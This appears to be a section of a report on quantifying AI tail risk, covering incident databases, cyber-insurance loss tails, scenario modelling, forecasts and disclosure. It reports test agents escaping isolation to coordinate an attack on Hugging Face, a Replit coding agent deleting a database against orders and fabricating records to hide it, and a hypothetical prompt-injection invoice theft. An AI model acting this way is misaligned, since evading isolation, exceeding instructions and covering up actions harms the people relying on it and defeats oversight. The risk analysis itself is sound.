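MIT's ratings come closest to a record of severity. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed a version of the tracker from 10 June 2026. Each incident has 30 ratings, one each for direct, indirect and inferred harm in ten categories. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1 and only ten are rated 5.

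Severity ratings can suggest a long tail, but they can't identify the distribution of losses because they only put incidents in order. Suppose 10% of incidents reach level 3, 1% reach level 4 and 0.1% reach level 5. If those levels begin at $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, the shares fit a power law with a tail index of 1, in which each tenfold increase in loss makes incidents ten times rarer. If level 5 begins at $54 million instead, they fit a lognormal. The power law puts one incident in 100,000 above $10 billion, while the lognormal puts one in 42 million above that amount.

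Publishing the boundaries in dollars would help, but the top level would still have no upper limit. Losses of $100 million and $100 billion would both be rated 5, although an analyst of the tail needs to tell them apart. Ratings for different kinds of harm are also hard to compare, because a 4 for privacy isn't necessarily as bad as a 4 for physical injury.

Giudici and colleagues treated the ratings only as a ranking. For each kind of harm, they counted how many incidents fell at each level from 1 to 5 and calculated versions of the Gini index, which economists use to measure how unequally income is shared. Their main index was highest for environmental harm (0.461), followed by infrastructure (0.459), property (0.450) and physical harm (0.438), and lowest for malicious content (0.359).

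This Gini index measures how unevenly the incidents are spread over the five levels. A Gini index of losses would instead measure how much of the total harm came from the worst incidents. If every incident had the same rating, this index would be 0.462. The index for environmental harm is close to that value because almost every incident has the lowest positive rating, and it would be the same if all of those incidents were rated 5.

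The paper also includes a measure that rises as ratings increase. For direct harm, it ranks malicious content first and environmental harm last, almost exactly the reverse of the Gini ranking. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high Gini index does not indicate greater severity, but they still suggest that the categories with the highest index may deserve closer examination. The incidents rated 4 or 5 are a better place to start looking for extreme harm.

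### RiskNet's power law describes news coverage

Zhang and colleagues report that the number of news reports per AI incident follows a power law with an exponent of about 2.53. On the usual definition, this means a tail index of 1.53. About 30% of the incidents in RiskNet have a single report, the average is 4.87, and the most-reported incident has 151.

News coverage is a poor measure of harm. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, a tribunal made the airline honour it. The case was widely reported, though it concerned only one passenger's refund. A faulty credit-scoring system could cost thousands of people far more and receive no coverage.

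The power-law fit is also doubtful as a description of how much coverage incidents get. Zhang and colleagues base it on a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales and report no comparison with a lognormal distribution. About 1,900 incidents have more than 20 reports. If the power law held above that level, about 85 of them should have more than 151 reports, but none does.

The method may have cut off the tail. To find reports of the same event, it runs two searches and keeps the 150 closest matches from each, and the largest incident has 151 reports. The method also tends to split events. In a test on 351 known incidents, it produced 476 groups. A looser rule, which merged two groups whenever any of their reports matched, had put more than 260,000 reports into one incident. The shape of the tail therefore depends heavily on how the software matches reports of the same event.

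None of these studies fits a distribution to financial losses or deaths from AI incidents. Cyber insurance is the nearest comparison with a measured tail.

### What cyber losses suggest

Insurers worry most about cyber events that hit many companies at once. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) uses smaller events of this kind, called "kittens", to estimate the shape of the tail, because only four catastrophes ("cats" in insurers' shorthand) with losses of $1 billion or more occurred from 2020 to 2024, the period studied.

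Henderson and colleagues had a language model read the descriptions in insurance claims and pick out those that belonged to a shared event. This produced more than 150 events, each with at least two victims, and over 5,000 claims. In a manual check of 300 of these claims, four had the wrong label. They measured an event's size by the number of victims because insurance payments leave out losses below the deductible and above the policy limit. They adjusted this number for how many claims they had from each year.

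The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test of Clauset and colleagues (p = 0.52, where 0.1 or less would have counted against it). Its tail index was 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare, and the fitted distribution has an infinite mean. A lognormal and a power law with a gradual cut-off each fitted slightly better on average, but chance could easily explain either difference. Henderson and colleagues used the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

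They refitted it to 10,000 resampled versions of the data and estimated how often events at least as large as the biggest one in their data would occur. That event happened in 2023, when attackers exploited MOVEit, a file-transfer program.

| Size of event | Average estimated interval | Standard deviation across fits |
|---|---|---|
| As large as MOVEit | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times as large | 28 years | 40 years |
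| 100 times as large | 206 years | 621 years |
| 1,000 times as large | 906 years | 4,486 years |

Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event a hundred times the size of MOVEit would cost about $200 billion, and conclude that the insurance market could bear such a loss every two centuries. But that interval is an average across fits, and averaging intervals understates the risk. If one fit gives an interval of 50 years and another gives 362, the average is 206 years, while the average yearly chance is about 1 in 88. The standard deviations suggest that the fits disagreed at least that much.

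Converting victims to dollars is also uncertain. CrowdStrike's faulty software update in 2024 was the most expensive of the four catastrophes, at $1.7 billion, but ranked third by number of victims. If losses grew in proportion to the number of victims raised to the power 0.7, the tail index for losses would be 0.74 / 0.7, or about 1.06, so the mean loss would be finite.

Earlier insurance research is inconclusive. The tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 that Chen and Wang collected for cyber losses agree fairly well with the new estimate. Estimates of losses from specific hypothetical disasters vary widely. Henderson and colleagues cite estimates from 0.2% to 2% of GDP, as well as a 2023 analysis by Eling, Elvedi and Falco that put losses from six extreme scenarios between $0.7 billion and $35 billion.

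The reason to expect heavy tails also applies to AI, because organisations share AI models just as they share software. Some AI incidents are cyberattacks and will appear in the same insurance claims. But the tail index of 0.74 can't be used for AI, because it comes from five years of data on insured organisations and covers no deaths or injuries. AI systems can cause harm through bad advice or physical machines as well as through networks.

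People may also react differently to AI incidents. During the 2017 NotPetya attack, companies that had not yet been hit switched off their computers as word spread, which limited the damage. Henderson and colleagues think such reactions could make their estimates too pessimistic, but people might not have time to react to AI agents that act within seconds.

### Selective reporting, missing exposure and changing systems

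An incident reaches a public database only if someone notices the harm, recognises that AI contributed, records it and tells others. The people who run the database then have to find the report and accept that it fits their definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues stress that the losses at these six stages compound. If dramatic incidents have a 90% chance of passing each stage, the database will include about 53% of them. If slow, diffuse harms have a 50% chance at each stage, it will include about 1.6%.

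Uneven reporting can make a tail look heavier or thinner than it is, and collecting more data in the same way would not correct the error. Suppose losses follow a power law with a tail index of 1.5, and an incident with ten times the loss is twice as likely to be reported. The recorded losses will then appear to have a tail index of 1.2, which means a heavier tail, up to the size at which all incidents are reported. But if the largest harms are spread thinly over millions of people, databases will miss them and the tail will look too thin.

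Databases also record almost nothing about exposure. The ten incidents with the top rating for direct financial harm are 0.7% of those reported, but the rate of such incidents per use cannot be calculated from these records. Rates are especially hard to estimate for deliberate harm, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and nobody reports failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine whether AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams were becoming more harmful relative to exposure, and could not classify either trend.

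Old incidents may reveal little about current systems. According to MIT, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents, after a sharp rise since 2022. The share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud and manipulation rose each year. A distribution fitted to all the years together would describe a mix of older and newer systems rather than the ones in use now.

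Cyber losses have changed as well. Henderson and colleagues' model predicts about one event ten times the size of MOVEit in 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, such an event would cost $10 billion, and a separate record of cyber catastrophes contains nine of that size since 1998. Henderson and colleagues note that 82% of the losses in that record date from 1998 to 2004, when computer worms spread widely. Including those early losses makes today's tail look too heavy if the internet has since become safer, but excluding them makes it look too thin if losses have been lower since then only by luck.

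### The Hugging Face attack and failures that happen together

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber security skills of about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, and many of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

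An analyst who treated the agents as independent would have missed this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has an average chance of 0.58% of joining an attack in a given test, and that this produces an average of seven attackers per test. If each agent decides independently, the chance of 30 or more attackers is less than one in 10 billion, and 700 is practically impossible.

Now suppose that no agent attacks anyone in 99 tests out of 100, but in the remaining test a plan to attack spreads among the agents and 700 of them join in. The average is still seven attackers per test, but an attack by 700 agents, which the first calculation ruled out, happens once in every hundred tests.

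Testing more agents one at a time would not have corrected the estimate, because an agent tested alone has no message board to read. The 700 agents took part in one attack, so they count as one observation, not 700, and provide very little evidence of how often such attacks occur.

Customers who use the same model can have failures at the same time, even if their systems never exchange messages. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of making a claim in a year, would expect ten claims a year. If the claims were independent, a year with 30 or more would come about once in 5 million years.

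Suppose instead that three model providers serve 800 of these customers in equal numbers, and that half of the risk to those customers comes from faults that affect everyone using the same provider. The insurer still expects an average of ten claims a year. But about once every 67 years, a single fault will produce around 270 claims. An insurer that kept enough money for 30 claims could not pay them, even though it had estimated each customer's risk correctly.

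### Are losses per incident growing?

Trout and colleagues argue that AI incidents are becoming rarer per unit of use while the worst ones are becoming more costly, which they call a sign of "thickening tails". Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which analyzed the incident and usage data, and several co-authors work for insurers. These companies have a commercial interest in AI insurance, though the paper describes its data and their weaknesses in detail.

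The company estimated the trend in incidents by averaging four measures: AIID entries, lawsuits, and safety figures published by OpenAI and by Anthropic. It estimated use by combining numbers of users, messages and tokens with spending by businesses. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew to 3.8 times its starting value and the use index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Leaving out any one measure gives a fall of between 69% and 89%.

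The fall is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The indices cover only three years, and some of the measures have no figures for 2023. The incident index also counts attempts that companies stopped, for example by banning accounts, together with actual harms. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller fall. OpenAI's content moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so moderation per message fell by only about 12%. Part of the growth in moderation could come from better detection, in which case the actual improvement would be larger.

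The evidence that losses are growing comes from individual cases. Trout and colleagues begin with Air Canada's chatbot in 2022. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, saying that false claims in AI-generated search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have also sued AI companies over deaths, and Trout and colleagues expect some of these cases could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

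A few cases cannot establish a trend, especially when the first involved so little money. AI and automated systems had caused serious harm before 2022. One of MIT's entries from 2018, involving harm to airline passengers and crew, has a physical harm score of 4. Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure, because a claim is not a proven loss and may concern events from years earlier.

We would expect the largest loss to grow even if the tail stayed the same, because there are more incidents. If losses follow a power law, 3.8 times as many incidents make the largest loss about 2.4 times as large with a tail index of 1.5, and about 4.8 times as large with a tail index of 0.85.

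Making a system safer can also raise the average severity of its incidents. Suppose a million uses of a product once led to 1,000 incidents, ten of them severe. After the developer fixes most of the minor faults, a million uses lead to 200 incidents, including ten severe ones. The severe share has risen from 1% to 5%, but the chance of a severe incident per use hasn't changed. This kind of improvement could produce both trends that Trout and colleagues describe, a falling incident rate and a growing average loss.

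There is still good reason to expect larger losses, because an agent that can move money or change software can do more damage than a chatbot that only answers questions. Trout and colleagues describe a Replit coding agent that deleted a working database after its user had told it to make no changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. If incidents per unit of use have fallen by 80%, the average loss per incident would have to rise more than fivefold for the average loss per use to increase. If losses have a heavy tail, a single catastrophe could raise the average that much.

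Insurers could test the claim by comparing, from year to year, the share of incidents that cost more than a fixed amount and the number of such incidents per unit of use. This would take far more data than anyone has published. If 1% of incidents cost more than $10 million one year and 2% did the next, an analyst would need about 2,300 incidents with known losses from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. The AIID contains 1,460 incidents from all years, and the insurers' index is based on 173 lawsuits filed over three years.

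## How can harms that have never happened be given a probability?

When a harm has no records to fit a distribution to, an analyst can write out a chain of events that would lead to it, estimate the probability of each link separately and multiply the estimates together. Risk analysts call such a chain a scenario. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) is inspired by the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by splitting it into smaller failures that engineers could assess one at a time.

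### An invented theft

Suppose thousands of companies let the same AI agent pay their invoices. An insurer wants to know the chance that a criminal tricks the agent into sending a large batch of payments to the wrong accounts, which has never happened. For the theft to succeed, a forged invoice with hidden instructions has to get past a filter, the agent has to follow the instructions, and the bank's fraud check has to let the payments through.

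| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Chance that the filter misses the invoice | 1% | 3.2% | 10% |
| Chance that the agent follows the instructions | 1% | 3.2% | 10% |
| Chance that the bank's check misses the fraud | 1% | 3.2% | 10% |
| Loss if the theft succeeds | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

The insurer is 90% sure that each quantity lies between its low and high values, and models each with a lognormal distribution. The yearly frequency of successful thefts is the number of attempts multiplied by the three chances. The middle values give about 1 in 3,200 a year. The low values give 1 in 500,000 and the high values give 1 in 20, a range too wide to be much use.

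Monte Carlo simulation narrows the range. A computer draws a random value for each quantity from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. The four quantities are rarely all high or all low together, so 90% of the results fall between 1 in 41,000 and 1 in 240. The average is 1 in 940, more than three times the middle estimate, because the high draws raise the average by more than the low draws reduce it. If the insurer wants a single figure for the chance of a theft next year, it should use the average.

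The same simulation gives the chance that a theft exceeds a given size (the exceedance probability), which is about 1 in 1,900 a year for $100 million and about 1 in 19,000 for $1 billion. Better evidence would help most on the number of attempts, which accounts for 39% of the spread in the frequency (measured as variance on a logarithmic scale). Each of the three steps accounts for about 20%.

### When two steps share a cause

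Suppose the filter and the bank's fraud check run on the same AI model, and half of the forged invoices that get past the filter do so because the model cannot recognise that kind of fraud at all. The bank's check will miss those too. The chance that it misses a forged invoice that got past the filter therefore rises from 3.2% to about 52%, and the average frequency of thefts rises from one in 940 years to one in 73 years. Testing the two safeguards separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still catch at least about 95% of forged invoices.

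Even if the safeguards fail independently, the insurer's errors can also share a cause. If criminals have better AI tools than the insurer assumed, it has set all three chances too low. When the three chances rise and fall together in the simulation, the middle estimate stays at 1 in 3,200, but the top of the 90% range rises from 1 in 240 to 1 in 70, and the average rises from 1 in 940 to about 1 in 220.

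Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report that most current models of AI risk treat their quantities as independent, and that this assumption is "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling every connection takes a lot of work, because five quantities have ten pairs that might be related and ten quantities have 45. Jackson and colleagues see this as a strong practical reason to keep risk models small.

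### Reactor methods without reactor parts

A nuclear engineer can draw a plant as pumps, valves and cables, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that this method doesn't transfer directly to a modern AI model, because the model has no comparable parts and can fail in ways that nobody included in the diagram. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

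This version starts with a systematic list of what the system can do, what it knows, what its tools and access allow it to do, and which areas of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths forward from a capability to a harm, and backward from a harm to the capabilities it would need. They then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

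The uncertainty in these bands grows quickly as the probabilities of successive steps are multiplied. If each of four steps has a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the whole chain has a chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. The list of capabilities may be the more useful part of the method, because it helps assessors look beyond the few harms people already discuss.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

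The most detailed numerical models come from SaferAI, a research organisation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates the expected loss in dollars a year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. To get the chance of success, the model multiplies the chances of completing each step of the attack. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

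Murray and colleagues first estimated each quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular task from Cybench or BountyBench, two security benchmarks. For each step, the experts estimated the chance of success given that the previous step had succeeded. These estimates can account for a cause shared by two neighbouring steps, but an expert could still overlook a cause that links the first step to the third, as in the invented theft.

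Collecting expert estimates takes considerable work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single scenario about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, then discuss them with the others and revise them. For the other eight scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

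In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. None of the four quantities drove the increase in every scenario, so a policy aimed only at the number of attackers, for example, would miss much of it.

AI appeared to reduce the risk in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the estimates without AI, which lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same. In the invented theft, narrowing the range for attempts from 2–50 to 5–20 leaves the middle at 10 but cuts the average from 16 to 11, so the expected loss falls by about a third. Some of the apparent reduction therefore comes from how Claude expressed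 uncertainty and is not evidence about espionage.

On the one scenario that both groups assessed, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's, and nobody knows which was closer to the truth.

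Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond, which would make the estimates too high. But the nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, and the experts had to rely on intuition to account for rare, enormous losses when they estimated an average. Murray and colleagues expect damage per attack to have a heavy tail and recommend modelling it separately. Jackson and colleagues point out that a total over a few chosen scenarios is best read as a lower bound, which can help to rank safeguards but cannot show that a system is safe.

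### Borrowing a distribution

Where even expert estimates are scarce, an analyst can start from the records of a similar process without AI. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls this a lookalike distribution. The records of conventional warehouse robots could stand in for AI-controlled ones, with one adjustment:

outcome = a draw from the borrowed distribution, with probability 1 − ε

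outcome = a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution, with probability ε

Here ε (epsilon) is a small chance of an extreme failure that the old records don't contain. As records of the AI system accumulate, the analyst re-estimates both parts.

Perrier demonstrated the idea on an invented delivery business with three stages, forecasting demand, picking goods and delivering them, and set ε at about 2%. In one simulation, using AI at every stage cut the chance of a total above 30 units from 17% to 5%, but raised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. In a second simulation, which moved the business between normal running and different degrees of failure, AI raised the average outcome from 39.6 to 43.9 and the chance of a total above 100 from 4% to 11%. These numbers follow from the assumptions, some of which are odd. For example, the forecasting errors meant to be extreme average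 3.7, while the ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10.

The hard part is choosing ε, the probability that a mistake is extreme. Say human clerks' payment mistakes cost $10,000 on average, and an analyst gives an AI clerk the same distribution plus a 0.1% chance that any given mistake costs $10 million. The average cost doubles to about $20,000. If ε should be 1%, the average is about $110,000. By the rule of three, the company would need 3,000 recorded mistakes, none of them extreme, to show with 95% confidence that ε is below 0.1%. Until then, the probability of an extreme mistake is the analyst's guess, even though the human records describe ordinary mistakes well.

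### Disasters that insurers have to price

Insurers regularly estimate losses from disasters that have never happened, using scenarios that someone else gives them. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, gives its underwriters a set of disaster scenarios and asks how much each firm would have to pay. In stress tests, bank supervisors similarly specify a hypothetical recession, with figures for unemployment and house prices, and check whether each bank would still have enough capital.

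The United States has applied this method to terrorism. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the federal government pays most of the insured losses from a very large attack. In return, insurers take part in a yearly "data call", estimating their losses in a scenario written by the Treasury (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*). Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers. An estimate from that year puts the number of participating companies at more than 700, compared with 57 underwriting firms in the Lloyd's exercises of 2023.

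The scenarios are specific. *Dark Speculation* quotes the 2024 data call, which describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and gives the wind direction. An insurer can look up which buildings it covers downwind and how many people work in them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants produced losses of more than $240 billion.

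These exercises estimate how much a disaster would cost, but someone still has to estimate how often it might happen. Adding detail to a scenario makes its cost easier to estimate but its frequency harder to define, because the chance of a bomb at that corner at that hour is practically zero. The useful probability is that of any similar attack, and someone has to decide which attacks count as similar.

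*Dark Speculation*, of which Carpenter is also a co-author, proposes a way to get both numbers. One group writes detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, a separate group of underwriters gives each one a probability and a range of losses, and the two groups repeat this regularly. Keeping the groups separate matters because people who have spent weeks making a story convincing are poor judges of how likely it is. Each round identifies some events that nobody had imagined, but nobody can tell how many more remain.

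In August 2026, Carpenter and colleagues proposed that the US government set up a yearly data call for AI catastrophes. They argue that insurers already know how to price much of the damage, since a hospital without computers loses about as much whether or not AI caused the failure. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. They also expect underwriters to calm some fears by giving little weight to the least plausible scenarios.

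They acknowledge that AI catastrophes could be global and could trigger one another, which no terrorism scenario has had to cover. Insurers would also estimate mainly the losses they insure, so a very large disaster could get a small estimate if most of the people harmed were uninsured. Even so, the exercise would give the public loss estimates that outsiders could check and dispute, and it would cost little enough to be worth trying even if the estimates weren't very accurate.

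### Asking experts and language models directly

Other researchers ask people directly for the probability of the final outcome, without working through the chain of events that leads to it. In June 2026, two groups at MIT published a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. According to the trade publication IDM, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 categories of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. When they assumed cost-effective countermeasures, they still put five above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

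*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much lower figures. It introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard that shows the median forecast from four leading language models. The institute also runs a panel of human experts, who answered a similar question in May and June 2026.

| Forecast | What counts as a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
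|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Delphi study | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | Above 10% for each of 18 risks | Not reported | Not reported |
| Human expert panel | Similar to AIRO's definition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO, 10 September 2026 | At least 10% of the world's population dies, with AI as the proximate cause | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

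The MIT experts' percentages for 2030 are at least 20 times as high as the language models', but the two groups were asked about very different events. AIRO's catastrophe kills a tenth of the world's population, or about 820 million people, which is roughly 800 times the smallest death toll that qualifies in the MIT study. The MIT definition also includes events that kill nobody but cause $100 billion in damage, as a single hurricane can.

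Converting one figure into the other would require knowing the shape of the tail. Suppose for simplicity that the MIT definition covered only deaths, the chance of more than a million deaths was 10%, and deaths followed a power law. With a tail index of 0.7, the value that Clauset and colleagues' data on wars suggest, the chance of 820 million deaths would be about 0.09%. With a tail index of 1.5, it would be about 1 in 235,000. So the same answer to the MIT question is compatible with answers to AIRO's question that differ by a factor of more than 200.

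Combining the MIT risks is no easier. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. If they all depended on a single cause, such as one very capable model that nobody could control, the chance could be as low as 10%. Categories such as dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks clearly overlap, so the true figure lies somewhere in between.

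Extinction is a different event from catastrophe. A Breakthrough Journal essay sceptical of extinction forecasts describes a 2025 RAND study which concluded that an AI-triggered nuclear war would not kill everyone, because there aren't enough usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people, so a forecaster who expected one could consistently give a high probability of catastrophe and a very low probability of extinction.

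AIRO and the human panel used similar questions, so the gap between 6% and 2% for 2050 probably reflects some real disagreement. The four language models' estimates also varied, from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their forecasts also show the risk growing quickly. AIRO gives a 0.01% chance within twelve months and 0.47% by the end of 2030, so the average yearly risk after the first year is about 14 times that of the first.

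The Forecasting Research Institute supports the use of language models by noting that one matched its best human forecasters on a forecasting benchmark in July 2026. A benchmark can score only questions whose answers are already known, and skill on those may not extend to unprecedented events decades away. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because these forecasters are built in the same way as the systems they assess. There is no obvious correction for bias either, since the language model in SaferAI's study gave lower risk estimates than the human experts, while AIRO's models give higher estimates than the panel.

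### Are such probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on forecasts of human extinction from AI. They made the case in 2024 and have since republished it in AI as Normal Technology as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do has to justify the restriction to the people it burdens, and that a probability estimated without a sound method can't provide that justification. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they say, people would ask for evidence before acting on it.

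They examine how a forecaster could persuade a sceptic. One way is to count past cases, as car insurers do. But no past case resembles extinction caused by AI, and the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, don't show whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate from a reliable theory. This helps with asteroid impacts because they are purely physical events, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Without past cases or a theory, the forecaster can only rely on their own judgement.

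Track records help little with that judgement. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and another gives it 0.47%. If 2030 ends without one, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a probability only 1.002 times as high as the second did, which is too small a difference to show which of them to trust about 2050.

AI as Normal Technology does not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Ransomware attacks happen every week, so SaferAI's models have past cases for some of their quantities, even if the data are poor. Breakthrough Journal's essay, which is also sceptical of extinction forecasts, recommends examining the actual paths to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the numbers, both of which a scenario model sets out.

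Murray and colleagues answer critics of quantification by arguing that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which a word such as "significant" does not. Two people who put the risk of the invented theft at 1 in 200 and 1 in 20,000 may discover that they disagree only about the bank's fraud check, which they can then test. Jackson and colleagues add that models with very different totals may still point to the same safeguard as the one that would reduce the risk most, and for some decisions this is enough.

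A decision may also be the same across the whole range of estimates. A safeguard that halved the frequency of the hypothetical theft would save an average of about $3,000 a year at the bottom of the 90% range and $545,000 at the top. Anywhere in that range, the safeguard is worth buying if it costs $1,000 a year and not if it costs $1 million. The insurer needs a better estimate only if the price is between about $3,000 and $545,000 a year.

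None of these replies justifies saying only that the chance of extinction is 10%, because policymakers can't inspect the reasoning behind such a figure or test any part of it. But they still have to judge the risk if they refuse to use a number, since any decision to allow or forbid a model's release depends on how dangerous they think it is. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a public justification applies to reassuring estimates as well as alarming ones.

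### The chance that the argument is wrong

Very small probabilities have a weakness of their own. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set it out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their main example. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, that figure holds only if their argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

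P(harm) = P(sound) × P(harm if sound) + P(flawed) × P(harm if flawed)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the harm has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Then

P(harm) = 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure of one in a billion. Lowering that figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total, because almost all the risk comes from the chance of a flaw.

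It is not pessimistic to assume that one argument in a thousand is flawed. An argument can rest on a wrong theory, an incomplete model or an arithmetic mistake. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert.

The same reasoning applies to the invented theft. The simulation put its average frequency at 1 in 940 a year. If the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that the scenario has missed an easier way to steal the money, one that would lead to a theft once in 20 years, the average rises to about 1 in 170 a year. Simulating from the original ranges could not have produced that figure, because they cover only uncertainty about the listed steps.

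The total probability of harm depends heavily on the chance of harm if the argument is flawed, which is a guess. If a flawed argument would leave the chance of disaster at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total is only two in a billion. People who find a flaw in a safety argument are left with whatever they would have believed without it, so the flaw alone doesn't make disaster likely. For a new technology, they may have little basis for any belief.

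Doubt can also lower an estimate, although the effect is much smaller. Suppose a forecaster uses an argument to estimate a 10% chance of catastrophe, but there is an even chance that the argument is worthless, in which case the forecaster would say 0.1%. The combined estimate is about 5%, half the original, whereas a one in a thousand chance of error multiplied the reassuring estimate by a thousand.

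A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and either one alone would establish the one in a billion figure, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total probability of harm falls to about two in a billion. But if both rely on an assumption that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, such as that the AI model behaves the same in tests as in use, the total rises to about one in 10 million.

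## What should a tail-risk report state, and what do developers disclose now?

A company that has counted its AI system's failures, fitted a tail distribution to its losses and estimated a few scenarios can put the results on one page. The example below is for a fictional online retailer whose AI agent answers customers' questions and can grant refunds, credit and discount codes.

| Entry | Content |
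|---|---|
| Event | The agent gives away money, credit or goods against company policy. Repeats of one mistake count as one failure. |
| Exposure | 100,000 conversations a day, or 36.5 million a year |
| Usage distribution | 70% delivery questions, 25% refunds, 5% account changes |
| Evidence | 5 failures in a random sample of 500,000 conversations, which auditors checked against order records |
| Best estimate | 1 failure in 100,000 conversations, or 365 a year |
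| 95% upper confidence bound | 2.1 failures in 100,000 conversations, or about 770 a year |
| Severity model | Half of failures cost less than $100 and 1 in 100 costs more than $10,000. Above $10,000, a power law with a tail index of 1.5 (95% interval 0.84 to 2.16) |
| Rival model | A lognormal with the same median and 99th percentile |
| Named scenario | A discount code spreads online before anyone cancels it: 1 in 500 a year, costing $1 million to $5 million |
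| Limit | A single loss above $1 million no more than once in 200 years |
| Result | Once in 180 years with the power law, once in 380 with the lognormal. The retailer treats the limit as breached. |
| Revise if | The model, its tools or its spending powers change; traffic passes 150,000 conversations a day; refunds pass 35% of traffic; the next 500,000 audited conversations contain 10 or more failures; or one failure costs more than $100,000 |

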